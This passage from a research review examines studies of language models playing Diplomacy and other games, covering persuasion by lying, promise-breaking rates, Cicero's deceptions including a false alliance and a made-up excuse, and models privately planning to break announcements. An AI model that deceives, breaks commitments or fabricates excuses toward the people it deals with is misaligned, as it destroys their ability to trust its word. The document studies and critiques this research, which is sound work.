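Lying and apologising may overlap. In the instructions printed in the paper, the researchers say that the other powers have been intent on destroying the player for the entire game, but they don't mention anything the player has done to deserve it. A model told to apologise might therefore have invented an offence. (These instructions name France as the persuader, although the main text names Turkey.) The researchers also sorted the results by the method they assigned, and a model asked to reason with its enemies could still have lied to them.

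The biggest limitation is that persuasion was tested on only one model, Mistral-Small. It had one of the lowest scores in the benchmark, and a stronger model might recognize a lie or respond better to a good argument. Using six copies of Mistral-Small doesn't help, because they would all share the same weaknesses. If it happens to be easily swayed by apologies, then apologies would look effective in the results even if they wouldn't sway other models. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that other models may be persuadable in different ways and leave that for future work.

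A better rating is also a weak sign of persuasion, since a listener could upgrade Turkey to "unfriendly" and still attack it on the same turn. The study in which humans played against Cicero used a stricter standard, counting an attempt as successful only if the other player changed a planned order.

### Do friendships slow a strong player down?

A player that persuades others to be friendly could do worse if it then becomes reluctant to attack them. Duffy and colleagues suggested this might explain why o3 led Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages (p = 0.021) but by only 0.65 with them (p = 0.79), although they did not test whether the two leads differed significantly.

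The explanation that friendship held o3 back also depends on how o3 regarded the other powers. The evidence of good relationships comes from how they rated o3. If o3, like most of the models, came to rate the others as enemies as it grew, its neighbours liked it more than it liked them, which should have made them easier for o3 to attack.

One way to check would be to compare how often o3 left an ally's undefended centre alone when it could exchange messages and when it could not. SPIN-Bench offers a little support for the general idea, since o1 finished all four of its games with fewer centres when it could negotiate, but those were single games.

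### Which kinds of talk go with success?

The persuasion experiment tested one method at a time, but human players usually combine several. Li and colleagues studied which ones are associated with success in 4,000 games from webDiplomacy, using Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to label every message for eight tactics. They also checked the models they tried on 128 messages from another set of games, and the models' labels agreed moderately well with those of three experts who co-wrote the paper.

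The table shows how each tactic relates to the number of centres a player gained in a year. The last column comes from a regression that controls for the other tactics and message length.

| Tactic | Correlation | Regression coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing concrete moves | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sharing information about other players | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Giving reasons | 0.18 | −0.18 |
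| Apologising | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Paying compliments | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Offering reassurance | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Sharing personal thoughts | 0.13 | −0.05 |

Players who gained centres used more of every tactic, partly because they talked more. When the regression controls for how much players talked, only discussing moves and building rapport still have a clear positive link with success. Reassurance has the most negative link, perhaps because players offer it when an alliance is already in trouble. Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than 6% of the variation in yearly centre gains.

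Eventual winners also used more of these tactics than losers who held the same number of centres. At five centres, winners used about 20 a year and losers about 12.5. The difference was statistically reliable from four to eight centres. This comparison partly controls for being ahead, but it groups players who have just grown to five centres with those who have just fallen to five, and their positions are very different.

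One exchange from the human games suggests why talk about moves might matter so much. Turkey apologized to Russia for stabbing it earlier and argued that they should work together, but it also proposed specific orders. Russia would attack Warsaw or Moscow, and a Russian army in Budapest would support another into Serbia. Russia ordered all of this, and Turkey supported the attack on Moscow on the same turn.

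### How the models' replies differed

Li and colleagues also compared human messages with replies from three fairly small models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral AI's Magistral (24 billion parameters), and a version of Llama 3 8B trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They took 1,000 negotiations from the human games and had the models reply to the other player's last message in each.

Magistral came closest to the human mix of tactics, and the R1-based model was furthest from it, especially in discussing moves and sharing information. All three models offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than the humans did. When they tried to build rapport, they tended to use stock phrases about continuing to work together. The humans joked, teased and complained, as in "lol, as I said in the beginning, I expected nothing from you".

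Reassurance, one of the tactics the models lacked, was negatively associated with gaining centres once the researchers controlled for other factors, so not every difference from humans is necessarily a weakness.

The researchers then trained the models on 18,420 human messages from phases in which a player gained centres. This brought the models' mix of tactics closer to that of the humans, but a reply can use humanlike tactics and still make no sense. In one printed example, the trained R1-based model promises to move an army from Belgium to Moscow and a fleet from Kiel to St Petersburg, neither of which is possible in one turn. Li and colleagues treat the reply as a sign of clearer planning, and under their definitions it would count as discussing concrete moves.

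The researchers scored single replies and never had the models play a game. They say they did not test whether a more human style leads to more wins.

### Alliances that last many turns

Lies beat honest arguments in the 2025 persuasion experiment, but each message only had to work once. The trials stopped after the negotiation, so Turkey never had to write the orders that might have exposed it. In a longer game, allies could have compared each promise with the orders that followed. The experiment can't show whether, over ten years, Turkey would have lost every ally it had because of the same lies, or whether Mistral-Small would have forgiven them as readily as GPT-4 forgave its invaders.

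The best evidence of long-lasting cooperation is still GPT-4's disarmament in 2023, which held for most of a ten-year game when nobody attacked. The players promised to leave one another alone, but winning at standard Diplomacy usually also requires allies to give up some of their own moves to support each other's attacks.

Chat models sometimes persuade other players and hold a coalition together. When Mukobi and colleagues had GPT-4 play under the standard rules, it took far more centres from other players than it did in Welfare Diplomacy. In one of the standard games, England and Germany allied against France, and in the fall of 1902 an English fleet supported a German army into Brest. But such attacks seem to be rare. In the SPIN-Bench games with messages, three OpenAI models together made only nine successful supports for another player's attack.

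There is even less evidence that chat models can mount a joint defence. In Every's account of its 2025 tournament, o3 organised a coalition that stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from winning, then betrayed Claude, one of its partners, and won. The coalition is a good example of several models acting together against a common threat, but it is a single anecdote.

None of these studies measured how long alliances last. Researchers could measure this from existing records by counting the years two powers go without attacking each other and how often they support each other's units in that time. To test whether models can hold a coalition together under pressure, researchers would also need to put different models in the same game and have one defect partway through.

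## How often do chat models break promises, and how much of that is deceit?

In 2025, Duffy and colleagues compared the promises of four chat models with the orders they gave next. On average, each model failed to carry out between 35% and 51% of its promises. The researchers call this the betrayal rate, but it includes changes of plan, forgotten agreements and badly written orders as well as lies. Promises of peace are a better guide to treachery, and the models broke those much less often.

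### Four meanings of betrayal

Suppose again that Germany wants to take Warsaw from Russia and is counting on the Austrian army in Galicia. Germany might feel betrayed in any of these cases:

| Case | What Austria does | Broken promise? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Promises support while already planning to hold | Yes | Yes |
| Dropped promise | Means to give support, then accepts a better offer from Russia before writing its orders | Yes | No |
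| Failed promise | Tries to give support but writes the order wrongly, so the army holds | Yes | No |
| Attack without a promise | Takes Munich while the German army is away, having never said it wouldn't | No | No |

The first three cases look the same to an observer, because in each one Austria promised support and its army stayed where it was. To tell a lie from a dropped or failed promise, the observer needs some record of what Austria intended when it sent the message.

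Players can also deceive without breaking a promise. They might invent a rumour about a third power, or attack an ally and then claim to have typed the wrong order. Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that some top players deliberately deceive others without ever saying anything untrue.

Researchers define deception differently. Wongkamjan and colleagues include some dropped promises. In their example, Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then goes to Denmark to defend against France without telling England. England may waste a unit supporting a move that never happens, much as if Germany had lied. But Germany meant what it said, so anyone studying whether a model intends to deceive needs to separate cases like this from lies.

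### How the promise tracker works

Duffy and colleagues used two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o as model judges. They tracked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3, Mistral-Small and Kimi-K2 for eight games each, always as France:

1. The first judge reads France's messages and picks out promises. It sorts them into defence (non-aggression or protection), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offence (joint attacks) and support (helping another power's units or backing its diplomatic position).
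2. If there are several possible promises, the researchers keep the one the judge is most confident about.
3. The second judge compares the promise with France's next set of orders and decides whether France kept it.

France can break a promise by attacking a power it said it would leave alone, by helping someone else attack that power, or by failing to do something it said it would do.

The first judge defines promises broadly. Its instructions include phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should...", which are often just suggestions. If France proposes a joint attack on England and Germany refuses, France may sensibly drop the idea, and the second judge could then record a broken promise. Conditional offers cause a similar problem. If France offers support on condition that Germany leaves Burgundy, and Germany stays, France has no obligation to help. But the second judge's instructions don't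 mention checking whether the other side met its condition.

To test the method, the researchers had three judges label the same 50 messages. The judges agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the judges agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. Suppose two judges each say "promise" for a randomly chosen 80% of messages. They would agree 68% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Actual agreement of 84% is halfway between 68% and 100%, so kappa is 0.5. Duffy and colleagues call this moderate agreement.

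The test's score is a weakness, but a bigger one is that all three judges were GPT-4o, set to different levels of randomness. They could agree and still all be wrong, for example by labeling suggestions as promises. Agreement with human Diplomacy players would be better evidence that the labels are correct.

### The rates by type of promise

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average promise-breaking rate, 35.2%, and Kimi-K2 had the highest, 51.2%. Kimi-K2's rate also varied the least from game to game. Duffy and colleagues describe the analysis as preliminary and find no clear relationship between a model's size and how often it breaks promises.

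The table shows what share of each type of promise the model broke. The figure in brackets is that type's share of all the promises the model made.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% (14.7%) | 10.4% (41.8%) | 59.8% (25.2%) | 65.8% (18.3%) |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% (7.9%) | 25.3% (48.8%) | 62.3% (25.6%) | 74.4% (17.7%) |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% (27.8%) | 23.2% (31.9%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 76.0% (35.0%) |
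| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% (13.3%) | 29.9% (30.4%) | 61.6% (47.9%) | 71.8% (8.4%) |

All four models broke roughly 60% to 78% of their promises to attack together or give support. They kept most of their promises of defence and neutrality, though Kimi-K2 kept only slightly more than half of its promises of defence.

Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were about joint attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. All the models often broke such promises, so Kimi-K2 might have the higher overall rate of broken promises just because it made more of this kind. The table can be used to check this. The researchers don't report the following figures, which are calculated from the published percentages.

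A model's overall rate is the sum, over the four types, of the type's share of promises multiplied by the share broken. For Kimi-K2:

(0.133 × 49.3) + (0.304 × 29.9) + (0.479 × 61.6) + (0.084 × 71.8) ≈ 51.2%

The same sum for Gemini gives 34.2%, one point below its published average, perhaps because the researchers averaged over games. Now suppose that Kimi-K2 made Gemini's mix of promises but broke each type as often as before:

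(0.147 × 49.3) + (0.418 × 29.9) + (0.252 × 61.6) + (0.183 × 71.8) ≈ 48.4%

With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2's rate of broken promises falls by less than three points, so the mix explains little of the 17-point gap. About 12.6 points come from Kimi-K2 breaking promises of defence and neutrality more often than Gemini did. The result depends somewhat on which model's mix is used, but with Kimi-K2's mix for both, promises of peace still account for about ten points, more than half of the gap.

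Combining defence with neutrality, and offence with support, makes the pattern easier to see:

| Model | Promises of peace broken | Promises of help broken | All promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 62% | 34% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 67% | 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 26% | 76% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2 | 36% | 63% | 51% |

Gemini and Kimi-K2 broke promises of help almost equally often, but Kimi-K2 broke promises of peace nearly three times as often as Gemini. For every model, roughly two thirds or more of the broken promises were promises of help.

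### Why missing help is weak evidence of a lie

Duffy and colleagues think the pattern suggests some understanding of the strategic drawbacks of a promise. On their reading, models make promises they can easily keep and break those that would most limit their freedom.

A power with no strategy could produce the same pattern. If France ordered every unit to hold every turn, it would keep all its promises not to attack and break all its promises to join an attack. The models weren't that passive, but Mistral-Small, which often left its units in place, also had the worst record on promises of help.

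Support is also harder to give than peace, because the model itself has to work out the order for another power's unit. Invalid orders probably account for some of the failures, but at most 14% of orders in the benchmark were invalid, while 66% to 76% of support promises failed.

In many cases the models may never have written the promised order. In SPIN-Bench, models that could negotiate very rarely ordered support for another player's attack. Those were different models in a different harness, but the result suggests that chat models talk about helping one another far more often than they actually help.

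Plans also change during negotiation. France might promise in the first round of messages to support Germany into Belgium, then agree with Germany in the third round to attack somewhere else. If the first judge picks out the earlier promise, France's attack counts as breaking it, even though Germany agreed to the change.

The second judge does have to label the reason for each breach as opportunistic, strategic, under pressure or chaotic. A breach is chaotic if the model had no strategy behind it and had said nothing to explain it. A count of these labels would roughly show how many breaches looked deliberate, but the published results sort breaches only by type of promise.

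If the support Austria promised doesn't arrive, Germany loses the battle for Warsaw whether Austria lied or forgot. The high rates of broken promises are therefore reasonable evidence that these models' offers of help were unreliable in 2025.

### What broken promises of peace can show

A model usually has to write an order to attack a neighbour, so an attack after a promise of peace is less likely to be an accident. Kimi-K2's record therefore matters more than its overall rate of broken promises suggests. It broke 30% of its promises of neutrality and 49% of its promises of defence, while Gemini broke 10% and 19%.

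Some of these breaches may still be innocent. Promises of defence include promises to protect someone, which a model can break by doing nothing. A model might also forget a peace agreement it left out of its notes, or make peace sincerely and then see an opportunity too good to miss.

The judge's mistakes matter most when breaches are rare. If the second judge wrongly labelled one kept promise in ten as broken, a model that kept every promise of neutrality would appear to break 10% of them, about the same as Gemini. So Gemini may have broken almost none of these promises. The same error rate could not account for Kimi-K2's 30%.

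The sample is also small. A single decision to invade Germany can break several promises at once, so eight games may contain only a few independent decisions about whether to betray someone. The difference between Gemini and Kimi-K2 is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between Qwen3 and Mistral-Small is too small to mean much.

Duffy and colleagues also found that models broke promises to their immediate neighbours more often than promises to other powers. They note that neighbours are natural early allies who later become competitors. Distance would produce some of this effect anyway, because France can't easily attack Turkey in the opening.

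The tracker can also miss betrayals, because it checks only the next set of orders. In the game described earlier, Kimi-K2 invaded Italy three movement rounds after offering it peace, so the tracker would record a betrayal only if Kimi-K2 had promised peace again just before attacking.

A player who waits to betray an ally can therefore score very well. If France promises Italy peace before each of ten sets of orders, keeps its word nine times and then invades, it has broken only 10% of its promises, but Italy may still lose the game. A better tracker would follow each agreement until someone broke it or both sides ended it, and would count how many alliances ended in a surprise attack.

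### How often do people lie in Diplomacy?

People can say which of their own messages are lies. In *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov and colleagues had Diplomacy players label which messages they sent were lies and which messages they received seemed to be lies. The paper defines a lie as a statement the speaker knows is false and makes to deceive the listener.

Wongkamjan and colleagues used the same approach in their 24 games between humans and Cicero, but players could also mark broken commitments, hedging about an alliance and anything else they felt was deceptive. The table compares these labels with the broken commitments an automatic detector found.

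| Human messages sent to | Messages | Marked as lies by the sender | Broken commitments detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other humans | 2,276 | 45 (2.0%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| Cicero | 5,151 | 273 (5.3%) | 63 (1.2%) |

The paper gives lower lying rates, 0.6% and 3.7%, because it divides both counts by all the messages that humans sent. The table divides each count by only the messages sent to that kind of player. By either measure, people lied to Cicero more often than to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people did so because they believed Cicero doesn't hold grudges.

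The lies to Cicero that people marked outnumbered the broken commitments that the detector found by more than four to one, so most of those lies probably didn't involve promising one move and ordering another. The detector also misses vaguer promises. In one example, a human playing Italy deceptively accepts an alliance with Cicero, which is playing Turkey. The detector finds nothing because Italy hasn't promised any particular move.

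Other players rarely noticed the lies. Humans marked 45 of their messages to one another as lies, and other players suspected only five of those, though they suspected 162 messages between humans in total.

These rates of 2% to 5% can't be compared directly with the chat models' 35% to 51%, so they don't show that models lie ten times as much as people. The human figures are shares of all messages, most of which contain no promise, while the chat models' figures are shares of promises. Someone who sends 100 messages, makes ten promises and breaks four has a rate of 4% by the first method and 40% by the second. The human labels also record what senders meant to do, whereas the model judges compare words with orders. If a player sincerely promises support and then forgets to give it, the promise is broken even though the player didn't lie.

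The settings differed too. The humans had ten minutes per turn and knew a program was among the players, while the chat models had instructions to expand aggressively. A fair comparison would apply the same two model judges to records of human games. People also say "let's attack England" and then change their minds, so the human rate might be surprisingly high.

### Newer tests that record the plan

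Two studies from 2026 come closer to identifying lies, though neither used Diplomacy. In both, researchers had models state their plans separately from what they told other players.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model announced an action to its rival and, in the same step, privately chose the action it would take, with options ranging from surrender to nuclear war. A difference between the two couldn't have come from a change of plan between speaking and acting, or from a mistake in difficult notation.

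OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did what they had announced 72% to 75% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so 50% of the time. Claude's record depended on how aggressive its action was. Payne measures aggression on a scale that ends at 1,000, which represents all-out nuclear war.

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its announcement | Did less than announced | Did more than announced |
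|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200 to 500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High (above 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

In one game, Claude announced nuclear posturing (175 on the scale) and then issued a strategic nuclear threat (850). Payne believes that Claude deliberately built trust when the stakes were low and exploited it later. A table like this could also arise without such a plan. Because the table groups turns by the action taken, a player that nearly always announced small steps and occasionally took a large one on impulse would look honest at low levels and deceptive at high ones.

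Claude Sonnet 4's rivals continued to trust it. They rated its recent announcements as highly credible 51% of the time and as not credible only 8% of the time. Sonnet 4's behavior differs greatly from the pacifist reputation that Claude Opus 4 gained in the 2025 Diplomacy tournament, though the two are different models.

A mismatch between what a model announces and what it does isn't always a broken reassurance. A model that threatens a nuclear strike and then does less has bluffed, but its rival is probably relieved. The simulation also sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent accidents. In Payne's account, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then struck. It announced and chose 725, but an accident raised the action to 1,000. Researchers therefore need to record a model's choice separately from the result.

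Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, used simpler games with five players and ten rounds. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then acted after seeing everyone's announcements. When a model broke its announcement, the researchers classed the breach as premeditated if the announcement had already contradicted the plan. This separates lies from later changes of mind if the written plan accurately reflects what the model meant to do, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it may not.

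When all five players were copies of the same model, the results varied enormously from game to game:

| Model | Fewest broken announcements | Most broken announcements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In the games where models broke their promises most often, over 90% of the breaches already appeared in their private plans. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless at least one player makes a sacrifice. It planned only 4.5% of its breaches in that game.

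A model can break its word often without taking advantage of anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each of them to order an expensive meal. Llama broke its word 98.4% of the time by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. This left all five copies of the model better off than if they had ordered what they announced. GPT-5.2 broke its word about as often, but by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one, and its copies got the poor result the game is designed to illustrate.

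A companion paper, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), deals with this problem by recording who benefits each time a model breaks a promise. The same could be done in Diplomacy, where few players would call it a stab if Austria abandoned a promised attack so that it could save its ally's capital.

### Was Cicero honest?

Because Diplomacy allows lying, people can disagree about how to judge even a proven lie. Researchers disagreed about this in Cicero's case before anyone tracked chat models' promises.

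Meta's researchers said they had trained Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to. Mike Lewis, one of its developers, said it would "never intentionally backstab". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined records of Cicero's games and concluded that it was "an expert liar". Their examples include:

- **A false alliance.** Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that they were ready to attack.
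- **Broken agreements.** Cicero agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed that Germany attack England. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to stab it first.
- **A false excuse.** After a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero could break an agreement without having lied when it made it, because it planned again after every message. It could agree to a demilitarised zone that matched its current plan and then find a better plan. Park and colleagues argue that the false alliance is different because Cicero had planned the attack with Germany before it reassured England, and the order of the messages supports their argument. Meta's safeguards checked messages against the moves planned for the current turn. A general offer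 to defend someone may not have mentioned any of those moves, which might explain how the message got through even though it was misleading.

These examples are hard to reconcile with "never intentionally backstab". They are weaker evidence against "largely honest", which is a claim about frequency. Park and colleagues report numerous cases but no rate, and both of their detailed examples involving England come from one game. In the later games with humans, the automatic detector found broken commitments in a smaller share of Cicero's messages than of people's. Cicero could have been more honest about its moves than its opponents were and still have told some serious lies.

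Some people would say that none of this is dishonest, because everyone who plays Diplomacy knows that others may lie. We don't usually call a poker player dishonest for bluffing. In the 2026 version of their paper, Duffy and colleagues make the related point that their chat models' betrayals happen only in a game "with clear rules and bounded stakes". They had also told the models to conquer the board and had not asked them to be honest, so a model that broke a promise was arguably following its instructions.

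Park and colleagues reply that we should judge the behaviour deceptive if we would call it deceptive in a person. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than telling the truth, a definition a program can meet without having beliefs or intentions. They also stress that Meta had tried to build an honest player. Cicero's lies therefore show that training for honesty can fail, even if the rules of the game allow lying.

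Both sides have a point, because they are partly answering different questions. Park and colleagues make a good case that Cicero deceived people. But lying in Diplomacy doesn't show that a system will lie elsewhere, just as it doesn't for a person who enjoys the game. Shi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke most of them in another, so a model's record in a single game, good or bad, is a poor guide to its general honesty.

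The excuse about the girlfriend is harder to defend as part of the game. Cicero's opponents had agreed to play a game in which people lie about their plans, but Meta hadn't told them that one of the players was a program.

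## Does betrayal come from planning or from imitating how the game is usually played?

The 2025 Diplomacy games don't show whether betrayal comes from planning or imitation. Some models attacked their allies at sensible moments, but their instructions were to conquer the board, and their training data probably included writing about Diplomacy, a game famous for backstabbing. Planning, instructions or imitation could each explain the attacks. Experiments with other games in 2026 give better evidence that newer models can plan a deception several steps ahead.

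The cause of betrayal affects how we should expect the same models to behave outside the game. A model that betrays a partner whenever it calculates that it would gain might do the same in a business negotiation, while one that imitates Diplomacy players might be reliable there. If the instructions cause the betrayal, users can change them.

### Three explanations

Suppose Austria has promised Germany peace. Germany moves its army out of Munich, and in the fall Austria takes the undefended supply centre.

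Austria may have planned this because it expected to gain more than it would lose. Put roughly, a planner attacks when

p × G > C

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is the value of what Austria would win and C is the value of the German cooperation it would give up. If models betray for this reason, they should form the intention before they attack. Betrayals should be most common where G is large and become rare when there is nothing to gain.

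The model may instead be imitating what it has read. Accounts of Diplomacy are full of betrayals, so a model might attack an ally at about the point where a betrayal usually happens in them. If so, its attacks and its language would resemble those in the accounts. Changing the payoffs would make little difference to its behavior, but it would play worse, and perhaps betray less, on a map that nobody had written about.

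Betrayal may instead come from the model following its prompt. In the 2025 harness, each power's system prompt includes the instruction to "expand aggressively" and sets world domination as the goal. If these instructions cause betrayal, it should become less common when researchers remove them, even if the map and payoffs stay the same.

The prompt, imitation and calculation can all contribute to one attack. The prompt may give Austria its goal, the model's training text may suggest a stab as a way to reach it, and calculation may identify Munich as the target. It therefore makes more sense to ask which of the three most influences how often, and when, a model betrays its allies.

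### Playing a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that we can use words such as "deceive" for a chat model if we think of it as playing a part. A language model predicts how a text will continue. If the text begins by describing a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is what a helpful assistant would write. If the conversation turns into a love triangle, the model may continue as the rejected lover, because its training text contains many such stories. By the same reasoning, a prompt that casts the model as Germany and asks for world domination may lead it to continue as a ruthless statesman.

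The comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor usually studies one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser who has not yet settled on a character. In their example, a game of 20 questions, a person asks a chat model to think of an object and then tries to guess it. At the end, the model names an object that fits all its answers. But if the person regenerates that last reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits just as well, so it can't have chosen one at the start.

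Similarly, when Austria promises Germany peace, the model may not yet have decided whether to attack Munich. Researchers could test this by saving the game just after the promise and replaying it repeatedly. If Austria attacked in half the replays, the model probably hadn't decided when it made the promise. If Austria attacked every time, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model could be making the same decision afresh each time from the same board.

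Shanahan and colleagues add in a footnote that a model could easily commit itself to an object by writing it down where the user can't see it. The private diary in the Diplomacy harness lets a model commit to a plan in the same way. If a model writes that it will take Munich in the fall, and the harness shows it that note again, its later reasoning is likely to follow the note. A plan that began as part of a role can then guide the model's moves like any other plan.

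The same paper suggests a way to tell three kinds of false statement apart by having the model answer repeatedly:

- A model that is making things up gives answers that differ widely in meaning.
- A model that learned something false in training gives much the same answer each time.
- A model playing a deceiver may also answer consistently, but it changes its answer to suit what the listener knows.

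Their example of a deceiver is a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows a car's mileage, another knows its age, and the dealer lies to each about the fact they don't know, so someone who plays both buyers can expose the lies. Diplomacy researchers can look for similar lies by comparing what a power tells each of its neighbours about the same plan. Every reports that o3 told different players different things for decades of game time, which fits this pattern, but it published too few of the messages for anyone else to check.

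Shanahan and colleagues' account mainly describes base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that turns them into commercial chat models. They say it is unclear how well the account holds after that training. The account also doesn't rule out planning, because a model has to choose moves that would work in order to play a cunning statesman convincingly. A successful attack on Munich takes it from Germany whether or not the model is playing a role.

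### The case for planning

Duffy and colleagues argue that betrayal comes from planning. They write that the models' timing of betrayals and long-term planning demonstrate "strategic reasoning beyond pattern matching". They base this partly on the models breaking some kinds of promise much more often than others, and partly on Kimi-K2 bullying a weak neighbour but giving way to a strong one.

Passive play could be a simpler explanation for the first finding, and Kimi-K2's position on the board for the second. To test the claim about timing, researchers would have to find every moment when an ally left a centre open and check whether models attacked more often then than at other times. The paper doesn't make this comparison.

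Welfare Diplomacy, a 2023 variant that rewards players for disarming, provides some evidence that models respond to payoffs. GPT-4 took far fewer centres from other players under its rules than under the standard ones. A model that plans should behave this way, but so should one that just follows instructions, because the prompt explained the new scoring.

The harness also collects each model's summary of the negotiations, in which the model states whether it intends to keep its agreements. Comparing these statements with the orders would show how many broken promises the model had already decided to break, but Duffy and colleagues don't report doing this.

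Even that comparison would leave some doubt about whether the model lied, because it writes its summary after making its promises and may have changed its plan in between. A note written before the promise, like the private plans Shi and colleagues collected in their 2026 games, would be better evidence of a lie.

### What Kimi-K2 wrote before it invaded Italy

The most detailed published evidence about the motive for a particular betrayal in the benchmark games comes from the diary of Kimi-K2, which was playing France. Italy met France's demands in the fall of 1906, and France offered to move an army to Tuscany in return. Before invading Italy in the spring of 1908, Kimi-K2 wrote in its diary that this army could threaten Italy and move to Rome in preparation for "further expansion", and that the French fleet in the Tyrrhenian Sea could support the move.

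The tactics are sound. Tuscany and the Tyrrhenian Sea both border Rome, so the army and the fleet could attack it together with a strength of two. Italy would lose the province if it had only a single unsupported army there. Kimi-K2's plan fit the position on the board and included the support the attack needed, which is hard to explain as a memorised phrase about stabbing allies.

However, the calculation covers only one move. Kimi-K2 doesn't mention its offer to Italy, that Italy had done what Kimi-K2 asked, or the cost of the attack (C in the formula above), such as Italy turning to other powers for help. Duffy and colleagues see the entry as calculated aggression and conclude that Kimi-K2 treats agreements with weaker players as temporary conveniences. But a model that had forgotten the agreement could have written the same entry.

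France's earlier offer might have been a trap. Moving an army to Tuscany put it next to Rome, and Kimi-K2 may have waited three rounds for its fleet to get into position. The model may equally have made a clumsy offer in 1906 and noticed only in 1908 how useful the army had become. A diary entry from the fall of 1906 describing the move to Tuscany as preparation for an invasion could settle this, but the paper doesn't print one.

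The phrase "further expansion" also echoes the system prompt, so we can't tell from the entry whether Kimi-K2 would have attacked without instructions to expand. The entry is good evidence that Kimi-K2 calculated its attack, but it doesn't show that Kimi-K2 had long planned to deceive Italy.

### The case for imitation

Diplomacy players have published strategy articles and accounts of their games for decades, many of them online, so chat models were probably trained on some of them. Cicero probably learned its false excuses for not replying from human games, which shows how a system can pick up deceptive habits from such material.

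Some of the chat models' language also seems to come more from fiction than from the board, such as R1's threat to burn a fleet that wasn't there. This suggests that the models' talk was partly imitation, but it doesn't show that imitation caused their attacks.

Duffy and colleagues list resistance to memorisation among the strengths of their test, because they think the game is too open-ended for a model to solve by recognising patterns or remembering training data. They don't test this claim, which they could have done by, for example, comparing play on the standard map with play on a renamed one.

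Models probably can't rely on memorised moves beyond the opening. Every game starts with the same 22 units in the same places, so a model could remember a good opening. After a few rounds, though, the players are usually in a position that nobody has written about, and a model that reaches the game year 1908 has to work out its own orders.

The variety of Diplomacy positions does little to rule out imitation as a cause of betrayal. A model could have learned a general habit, such as attacking a neighbour that has left a centre undefended, and applied it in positions it had never seen.

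To explain why models held their units so often, Duffy and colleagues also suggest that the models may have seen little about Diplomacy strategy in training. This seems to conflict with the idea that the models copied their betrayals from training data. Both could be true if models have read more stories about treachery than explanations of how to order a support, and popular writing about Diplomacy does tend to dwell on ruined friendships.

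Chan (2026) suggests another possible reason for the holding, a general caution in language models that he calls a "turtle" bias. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, he had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 play a variant of Diplomacy set in ancient China. In the ordinary version of the experiment, 44% of orders from the state he studied most closely were holds. If the cause is caution rather than a lack of Diplomacy knowledge, teaching a model more about strategy might not reduce the holding.

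The evidence for this is limited. Han, the state in question, was the smallest and weakest on the map, and a weak power often has good reason to stay where it is. Forceful prompts also made Mistral-Small hold much less in 2025. They could have done so by countering a tendency toward cautious play or by supplying information about strategy that the model lacked.

### How far to trust a private diary

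The reasons a model writes in its diary may not be what caused its orders. They could be a plausible explanation for a move it would have made anyway. People also give sincere reasons for decisions they made on other grounds.

In some games in Chan's experiment, Claude received a passage from the I Ching, an ancient Chinese book of divination, before each of Han's turns. The book has 64 figures called hexagrams, each with its own commentary. Claude was instructed to interpret the hexagram in light of the situation and then write its orders.

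Claude referred to the hexagram in its reasoning for 77% of its orders. Chan then sorted the hexagrams by theme (advance, retreat, wait or cooperate) and checked whether the theme predicted what Han did. He found no sign that it did (p = 0.95), so the advice Claude cited seems to have had no influence on its choice of action.

Chan followed this up by replaying 40 saved positions without any memory of earlier games. Claude faced each position with an ordinary request to reflect, with an I Ching passage and with a tarot reading, eight times each, for a total of 960 replays. Because a model can give different orders each time it sees the same prompt, Chan first measured how much the orders varied when nothing changed. The measure is based on how many orders two sets have in common. In its standard form, it is

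D = 1 − (orders in both sets) / (orders in either set)

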